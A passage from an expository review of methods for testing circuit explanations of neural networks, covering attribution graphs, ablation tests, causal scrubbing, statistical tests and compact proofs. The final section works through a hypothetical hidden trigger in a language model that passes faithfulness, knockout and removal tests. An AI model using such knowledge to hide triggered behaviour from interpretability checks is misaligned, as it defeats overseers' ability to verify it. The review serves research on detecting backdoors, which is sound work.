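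3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, and the divisors used in normalisation.
4. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the direct routes between them.
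5. **Prune it.** By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

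Running the replacement model from step 2 without corrections is a demanding test, because a mistake in any layer can spoil the output. With the largest transcoder, it chose the same next token as the original 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

After step 3, the corrected model matches every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the features. A transcoder with useless features would match just as well, but its error terms would be larger.

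Freezing the attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. The error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A path traced back from the output therefore ends at any error node it reaches, because the graph does not show where that node's value came from.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge weight and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is given by

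$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates the definitions. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that come from features or embeddings instead of errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of complete paths to the output that start at an embedding and run only through features. For a graph with one output, if $I_t$ is node $t$'s influence on that output (1 for the output itself) and $e_t$ is the share of its inputs that come from errors, then

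$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t (1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} I_s,$$

where the first sum covers only nodes that have inputs.

A small graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport might contain one feature that detects his name, another that represents basketball, and a single error node that feeds the basketball feature.

| Node | Inputs | Influence on the output | Share of inputs not from errors |
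|---|---|---|---|
| Output "basketball" | 90% basketball feature, 10% embedding | 1 | 100% |
| Basketball feature | 50% name feature, 50% error | 0.9 | 50% |
| Name feature | 100% embedding | 0.45 | 100% |

The completeness score is (1 + 0.45 + 0.45)/2.35, or 0.81. The embedding has an influence of 0.1 directly and 0.45 through the two features, so the replacement score is 0.55. The other 0.45 comes from the error node. Nearly half of the influence on the output is therefore unexplained, but the completeness score is still high because two of the three nodes have no error inputs.

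The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the length of the paths. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is $0.8^n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

This probably explains much of the difference between two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder and the other uses a separate transcoder for each layer.

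| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single prompt. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer to carry the same information forward, which makes the paths longer. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

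Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. The transcoder with the better replacement score could then be the less faithful one.

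Pruning lowers the scores because the pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. Scores from different tools may not be comparable. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, that give credit only to features the researcher has grouped.

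### Why a high graph score differs from passing an ablation test

The completeness score of an attribution graph measures a share of traced influence on one prompt. It is calculated without removing anything, so it cannot replace knockout completeness or the removal test. It is also not a share of the logit, because it adds up the absolute values of influences. If one input adds 5 to a node and another subtracts 4, they count as 9 units of influence, although together they add only 1.

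An attribution graph can show two redundant routes if both are active on a prompt, whereas a search that ablates one component at a time can miss them because ablating either one might change nothing. But the graph leaves out backups that are inactive on the prompt, as well as features that matter because something has switched them off, and these omissions do not lower its score. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about a famous person requires these inactive features, which the graph omits by default.

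The frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap in the explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

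IOI would be one of the hardest cases for this method. Much of the published circuit determines where the Name Movers attend, and an attribution graph treats those attention patterns as fixed. The graph could show information flowing from "Mary" to the output without explaining why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John". This omission would not lower either score, because the attention patterns are not nodes.

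Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The two had an average rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

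These results support using the graphs as rough guides to which features matter. They are weaker evidence for individual paths, partly because the experiments also froze the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that the method almost guarantees that a direct effect of one feature on another will be confirmed, so only the indirect effects really test the graph.

### Matching an MLP by a different computation

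Even a graph without any errors could describe the wrong computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple example. The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, since

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly, as 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a special feature that recognises $p$ and produces the whole answer at once:

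$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The penalty on activity encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for three. The original model has no such feature and handles each number separately.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the special feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places when the input is $p$. If the first number in the input drops to 0.8, the correct output is (0.8, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Its three outputs change together, even though the three numbers are independent. The error can still be zero at $p$, so an attribution graph for that input could get perfect scores while showing the wrong mechanism.

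Olah also tried to fix this by penalising the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the model's to small changes in the input. The penalty removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism, and that an exact match may be the wrong goal for models with superposition.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. It shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't show how common it is in language models. Olah also argues that the problem should be limited because a transcoder replaces only one step at a time, so it has less room to diverge than a network that only has to match the final output.

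*Sparse Transformer* trained a transcoder on an MLP from a model trained on text, where the true neurons are known. The transcoder had as many features as the MLP had neurons, and the same number active at once, so a perfect copy was possible. Its normalised error was only about 1%, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.71, where 1 would be identical. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.47. A transcoder can therefore closely match an MLP's outputs while its features differ considerably from the MLP's own.

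### Trying features on other prompts

An attribution graph explains one prediction, so its features may not be the ones the model uses on a similar prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A graph for one of these prompts might correctly identify a feature that promotes "during", but that feature may not produce the word on other prompts.

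Arithmetic is easier because researchers can list every case. Ameisen and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then corrected several labels they had based on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Researchers have tested whether selected features keep their roles in ordinary language. Hanna and Mueller repeated their interventions on Pythia-70M with almost 8,000 sentences of each type, including the original ones, and again reversed the model's preference. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, the paper picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including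 a group that seems to make the model name a capital. It then varied the activation of the group's highest-scoring neuron on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

That is good evidence that the neuron has a consistent role in these questions, but it does not test the rest of the circuit, such as whether the same connections carry the answer for a city in another state. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes a broader check, building graphs for the capitals of all US states and measuring how stable the graphs are across prompts.

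## Tests designed to find what a circuit leaves out

Building a graph for every state capital tests an explanation against a variation researchers chose in advance. Other tests search for a case in which the explanation fails. The search can cover the choice of components to ablate, the values that replace them, every activation swap a hypothesis allows, or every input in a defined set. A wider search can support a stronger conclusion but takes more computation, and the strongest guarantees so far cover only very small networks.

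### Ablating only some of the other components

Ablating everything outside the circuit at once hides components whose effects cancel, like the two heads in the earlier example, where one raised Mary's logit by 1.5 and the other lowered it by the same amount.

A pruning algorithm can exploit such cancellations on a large scale. Researchers working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that can be switched off separately, report similar problems when they prune graphs of language models. They argue that in a very large graph, an algorithm can get almost any output while keeping very few nodes, simply by ablating important nodes whose effects offset one another in the right way.

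Their remedy is to keep the circuit and ablate a random selection of the other components, which is called stochastic ablation. Suppose that outside component $i$ adds $a_i$ to the logit difference, and that $r_i$ is 1 if the test ablates it and 0 if not. If the contributions simply add up, the logit difference changes by

$$\Delta = -\sum_i r_i a_i.$$

Ablating everything sets every $r_i$ to 1, so $\Delta$ is zero whenever the contributions cancel. If the test instead ablates each component with probability one half, the average of $\Delta$ is still zero, but its typical size is

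$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

For the two heads this is about 1.06, because half of the selections remove one head without the other. The test has to measure the size of each change, because averaging the signed changes would hide the cancellation again.

Ablating random selections of components outside the circuit rarely finds the most damaging selection. Suppose 20 of these components each add 0.3 to the logit difference and another 20 each subtract 0.3. Ablating a random selection typically changes the logit difference by about 0.95. An adversary, which is an optimiser that searches for the most damaging selection, would ablate only the 20 that add and lower it by 6. The parameter decomposition researchers first trained their decompositions with random ablations and later with adversarial ones.

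An adversary with no restrictions can also make a faithful circuit fail the test by exploiting noise. Suppose that each of 1,000 irrelevant components adds 0.01 to the logit difference or subtracts 0.01 from it, at random from prompt to prompt. Ablating a random half of them typically changes the logit difference by 0.16. An adversary that chooses separately for each prompt can ablate the 500 or so that add 0.01, which lowers the logit difference by about 5, more than GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI.

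The researchers therefore restrict the adversary to one choice per node for a whole batch of prompts. It must either ablate the node whenever the circuit does not need it or never ablate it. A node that helps by chance on one prompt hurts on another, so in this example, with a batch of 1,000 prompts, the adversary could lower the average by only about 0.13. It can still exploit effects that are consistent across prompts, which are the ones a circuit should explain.

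Varying the ablation also makes it harder for a circuit to benefit from a shrunken residual stream, as the pruned pronoun circuits did. The researchers say that varying it removes the need to hold the normalisation divisors constant.

A circuit that passes gives the right output whichever of the tested components are present, but it may still omit a backup, such as Q in the earlier example where either P or Q is enough. Finding Q also requires ablating parts of the circuit, as the greedy search for knockout completeness does.

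### Statistical tests of six circuits

Any ablation changes the output a little, so researchers need a way to decide which changes matter. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use statistical tests for this. Each one starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the test tries to reject. In their three strictest tests, a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null hypothesis:

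- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters more than at least 90% of edges that are presumably useless. To get these useless edges, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes one new edge at a time.

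The tests covered two circuits in models compiled with Tracr, where the correct circuit is known, and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of those four, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known circuits | Compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
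| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the Docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The paper's main text lists it as passing, but an appendix says that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges can be distinguished from useless ones.

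The independence test looks for omissions most directly. It can detect information outside the circuit even if the rest of the model performs at chance, because its scores may still rise and fall with the full model's. Shi and colleagues shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times and compared the dependence in the real pairing with that in the shuffled ones. For IOI, only about 1% of shuffled pairings showed dependence as strong as the real one. Something outside the published circuit therefore carries relevant information, although the test does not identify it or show how much it contributes.

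Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. A circuit can pass because there was too little data to reject the null hypothesis, and the study did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test can also miss large errors. For example, a circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass.

Two easier tests compare the published circuits with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's could be removed without lowering faithfulness.

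The other comparison removed circuits from the model. With resampling, but not with zero ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit changed the score more than removing the entire model did. Resampling everything is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which may change the output more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

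### Certifying whole ranges of values

These tests use a limited number of prompts and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs for every input in a region without trying each one.

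For a circuit $C$ and model $M$, they certify that

$$\|C(z \mid \alpha) - M(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a set distance of the test inputs, where $\alpha$ is the fixed replacement for everything outside the circuit and $\delta$ is the allowed error. To do this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full model, feed both the same input and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee holds the input fixed and lets $\alpha$ range over every value that the outside components take on inputs in a region.

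They tested small image classifiers, with neurons as the circuit components for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. For each dataset, they ran an ordinary greedy search on 100 batches and counted how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the allowed error over the whole range.

| Images | Circuits that hold for all nearby images | Zero-ablation circuits that hold for all replacement values | Mean-ablation circuits that hold for all replacement values |
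|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Airport runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

A search that calls the verifier before removing each component gets 100% in every column by construction. For nearby images, the certified circuits averaged only about one to three more components than the ordinary ones, so most of the ordinary circuits were missing something small but necessary. Certification took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

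Requiring a circuit to work with every replacement value also rules out some problems that cancellation causes. Normally, adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as with the nodes that always output −1 and +1. But if a circuit stays faithful under every combination of outside values, adding a component only fixes one of them to a value already covered. Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging such a circuit never makes it unfaithful, provided the range of replacement values covers the test inputs and includes every mixture of values from different inputs.

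Under the same condition, a greedy search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. Without that condition, the search may stop too early. For example, it would keep both the −1 and +1 nodes, because removing either one alone breaks the circuit.

These guarantees do not by themselves reveal a backup either. Hadad and colleagues offer a way to look for one by searching for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. If P and Q are both necessary, each is a blocking set by itself, but if either is enough, only the two together form a blocking set. In their experiments, they listed blocking sets of up to three components and used them to calculate a minimum size for any faithful circuit.

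The method depends on verifiers, which cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Nearby inputs are also easier to define for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, than for text, where a token such as "Mary" can only be replaced by another token. The important variations for a language model are therefore usually whole new sentences.

### Causal scrubbing

Besides the claim that 26 heads matter, the IOI account includes claims about what information each class of head carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test of such claims. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph whose nodes each compute something understandable, then matches the nodes to parts of the model. The test then replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so makes no difference.

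In Redwood Research's example, the input is three numbers, and the right output is "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A of the model checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. It also says that part C and the third number are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test could proceed as follows:

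1. D should be true. Choose another input for which that holds, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be true. Choose an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). Run A with 9 as the first number and take the other two from a random input.
3. For (8, 0, 4), B should be false. Choose an input whose second number is at most 3, such as (6, 2, 5). Run B with 2 as the second number and take the other two from a random input.
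4. Run C on any random input.
5. Give these results to D and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7), which is "true".

If the hypothesis is correct, D still outputs "true". Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5. Under the hypothesis, the test can use 4 instead of 9 in step 2, since both are greater than 3. A then switches off, and D wrongly outputs "false". If the model relies on C, the random input in step 4 will cause errors too.

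Repeating this with many inputs gives an average loss $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$, which Redwood Research converts to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs, so a score of 0% means the hypothesis explains nothing about why the model does well.

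*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing, unlike an ordinary circuit test, intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, causal scrubbing reduces to resampling the edges outside the circuit when the hypothesis specifies only which paths matter.

Redwood Research first tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis named three heads that pass information directly to the output and described what they read. Testing the description of two heads recovered 88% of the loss, and testing the description of the third recovered 84%. Testing both descriptions together recovered 72%, in runs that combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The hypothesis was therefore roughly right but missed some routes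 or described some features incorrectly.

The test also helped find omissions in an account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. In a two-layer model, the usual simple account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised the account so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one, information from the first layer could arrive by more routes, and three first-layer heads were treated separately. The revised account recovered 86%.

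In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, co-author Buck Shlegeris calls this measure by far the most reasonable one available. He reports mediocre results on IOI and suggests that few researchers use the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replies that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well.

### False hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

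A false hypothesis can recover all of the loss if the swaps make some answers better and others worse. Suppose a model adds up a list of numbers, but its total is always 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. A researcher wrongly claims that the model ignores the last number, so the test replaces it at random.

| Actual last number | Replacement | Original error | Error after the swap |
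|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 before and after the swaps, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the scrubbed output with the model's own output would reveal the problem, because half of the swaps change the total by 2. Checking individual inputs instead of the average loss would also reveal it. This cancellation can happen only when the model makes errors that a swap can correct.

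Redwood Research gives two further examples. A hypothesis that leaves out the Negative Name Movers gets a better result, which can offset a loss elsewhere, such as from omitting a helpful component. The test can also remove noise by accident. If two noise terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Resampling them separately reduces that variance to 2, so the scrubbed model may perform better than it should.

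Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add to the hypothesis whichever details change its score most. If adding the Negative Name Movers lowered the score considerably, the original hypothesis must have left out something that matters. Combining two hypotheses that divide the model into incompatible graphs remains an unsolved problem.

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. In the pruning experiment where the two people always had opposite genders, it could not distinguish a detector of the first person's gender from a detector of the second's. It does not require detailed explanations either. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a model sorts a list is compatible with any sorting algorithm.

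### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to guarantee a minimum accuracy across a defined set of inputs. Researchers could get the exact accuracy by running the model on every input, but this takes too long for most tasks and requires no understanding of the model. The explanation should shorten the calculation. A better explanation therefore gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy or needs less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the closeness of the guarantee as a measure of the explanation's accuracy, and the amount of computation as a measure of its simplicity.

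Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers with one layer and one attention head. The models take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

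The proof assumes that the parts the explanation does not cover take whatever values would lower the model's performance most. The paper calls this pessimal ablation. Unlike zero or mean ablation, it cannot make an incomplete explanation look better than it is.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on the explanation to different degrees and ran them on 151 trained models. The table shows average results for some of the strategies.

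| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof needs over four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the model gets certain simpler inputs right, it must also get the more varied inputs between them right.

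The last two rows show how much weaker a bound can be when a proof ignores relationships between parts of the model. Suppose one part contributes 5 and another −5 on some inputs, and the signs are reversed on the others. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the variation that two parts share into a single calculation.

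Small errors with no known pattern, called structureless noise, prevented a shorter proof from giving a useful guarantee. One direction, about 620 times as strong as the next, explains almost all of the matrix that determines attention, so approximating the finished matrix with that direction causes little error. But calculating the matrix takes a lot of computation. A shorter proof would instead approximate the matrices it is made from and then bound how their errors combine. The resulting worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

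The same difficulty arises when an adversary exploits noise separately on each prompt. Restricting the adversary solves it for an ablation test, but a proof with such a restriction would no longer guarantee the result. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, a poor bound in a larger model could come from noise even when the explanation captures the main mechanism. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior.

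Compact proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In their main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network.

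The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how much higher that network scores the right answer than the alternatives on each pair. It then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If even the largest possible difference couldn't change the answer, the program counts that pair as correct. A false explanation can lower the accuracy that the program guarantees, but it can't raise it above the real network's true accuracy.

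Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee. The new explanation includes structure that both had missed. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, and computing the guarantee was three times faster than checking every pair. For the other 55%, the bound alone does not show whether the network works differently from the explanation or the proof underestimates the network's accuracy.

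Even a tight proof that takes little compute to check covers only the property it proves. The model may do other things that do not lower its accuracy on the task. A proof can also rely on P and leave out its backup, Q.

### Coverage, cost and scale

The tests that guarantee the most have so far covered the smallest models.

| Test | What it covers | Cost | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
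| Stochastic ablation | Random selections of components outside the circuit | One run per selection | Language models |
| Adversarial ablation | The most damaging selection the adversary can find | An optimisation for each batch | Language models |
| Statistical tests | Sampled prompts, with 100 random circuits or up to 10,000 random edges for comparison | Minutes for hundreds of circuits on one graphics processor | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
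| Certified ranges | Every input or replacement value in a continuous range | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | Small image classifiers |
| Causal scrubbing | A random sample of the swaps that a hypothesis allows | Up to 51 inputs combined in one run | GPT-2 small, on IOI |
| Compact proofs | Every input in a finite set | 2 to 34 million operations for the proofs shown above | A transformer with one layer and one attention head |

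## Whether a circuit score can rule out other computation

Certified ranges and compact proofs cover every input in a set, but they don't yet work on large language models. For those models, the usual evidence is a score on sampled prompts. A reader can get from such a score to a claim about the whole model in a few short steps, as in this version for IOI:

1. With the other heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these prompts.
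2. So the 26 heads are enough to produce most of the model's preference for the right name on these prompts.
3. So they are the mechanism by which the model chooses the name.
4. So the model does nothing else relevant.

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behavior under the ablation used. Showing that the circuit is the mechanism the full model uses requires more evidence, because other components may do the same job and the circuit's heads may work differently once the rest of the model is ablated. Knockouts and interventions on particular heads can provide some of that evidence.

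A circuit score also needs a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

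The last step fails even if the 26 heads really are the mechanism for IOI. That claim is about how the model chooses between two names in sentences from 15 templates, while the conclusion is about anything the model might do with any text. The score compares two averages over the task distribution $D$:

$$F_D(C) \approx F_D(M).$$

Ruling out other computation would require something closer to

$$C(x) \approx M(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

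with every output compared. Even this would leave out computation that never affects an output. Nothing measured on $D$ limits what the model does on inputs that $D$ never produces, and drawing more prompts from the same templates only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

Testing an explanation on prompts sampled from a model's actual use would help somewhat. If the explanation holds on all of 100,000 randomly drawn prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that exceptions occur on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of that kind. At that rate, a model that answers a million prompts a day could still produce about 30 exceptions in that time.

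### How papers describe their circuits

Some papers describe circuits in stronger terms than their tests support. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models to find out whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning. They first describe a circuit as a small path that "contains all of the mechanisms underlying its behavior on a task of interest". Their formal definition requires only the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on the task. If a model has two mechanisms, P and Q, and either is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit with P alone meets that definition but leaves out Q.

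The claim covers only one task at a time. The paper also warns that ordinary ablation experiments do not prove that researchers "have captured all relevant units". It argues that circuits avoid many of these problems because they are both necessary and sufficient. But a circuit can be both and still omit an alternative route, as the example with P, Q and R showed.

The paper found little overlap between circuits for different formal tasks, and therefore no single network for formal language. Low overlap would be good evidence of separate mechanisms if each circuit contained its whole mechanism, but searches on a single task can also return circuits with few edges in common, as they did for IOI. The paper's other measure is less affected by this problem because it involves running each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional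 ones, which suggests that the formal tasks may share mechanisms.

Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning in *MechRL* to train a program that removes edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the KL divergence from the full model low. Each behaviour had twenty pairs of prompts. Khadka recognises that a high score can be an artefact of the reward and adds three checks. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the heads that earlier researchers identified by hand. Khadka writes that recovering those heads "shows the circuit captures the real mechanism".

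The program did well on these checks, even for behaviours that were not in its training. On a task about choosing a pronoun, its circuit of 628 edges scored 0.997 and contained all seven known heads. This is good evidence that the circuit includes important parts of the mechanism, but it is no evidence about parts that the earlier researchers missed. A circuit of 628 edges can also contain much more than those seven heads. The program chose only from the 3,000 edges that a gradient estimate ranked highest on the same task, so the other 29,000 or so could not enter the circuit, even if they matter on other text.

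At most, the two papers describe a circuit as the entire or real mechanism for a task. Neither claims that the model does nothing else, though a hurried reader could infer this from the description.

Other researchers report the limits of their circuits alongside the results. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit completes "the bulk" of the task, and add in their abstract that their three criteria "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, argues that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and analyse, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary task. Attempts to do so have been less successful. Good scores on the chosen tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well circuits would explain the rest of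 a model.

### A hidden trigger that passes the tests

Suppose a model performs IOI normally, but prefers the wrong name whenever a rare token appears earlier in the text. One head detects this token. Let $a(x)$ be the circuit's contribution to the logit difference, and let $d(x)$ be 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is not. The full model's logit difference is

$$m(x) = a(x) - 10\,d(x).$$

$a(x)$ is 4 on every prompt when the circuit runs and 0 when it is ablated. The proposed circuit does not include the detector.

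No test prompt contains the rare token, so the detector's output is the same on all of them. Mean ablation replaces that output with its average, which is the same value.

| What runs normally | Logit difference on test prompts | Logit difference with the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | −6 |
| Circuit alone | 4 | 4 |
| Full model without the circuit | 0 | −10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The tests use only the middle column, where the circuit is perfect:

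- **Faithfulness:** The circuit keeps 4/4, or 100%, of the logit difference. The KL divergence is also 0, because ablating the detector changes no logit.
- **Knockout completeness:** Knocking out any part of the circuit changes $a(x)$ by the same amount in the circuit and the full model. The detector adds 0 to both, so the gap is 0 for every subset, and even an exhaustive search would find nothing.
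- **Removal test:** Without the circuit, the logit difference falls to 0, exactly as it does when everything is ablated.

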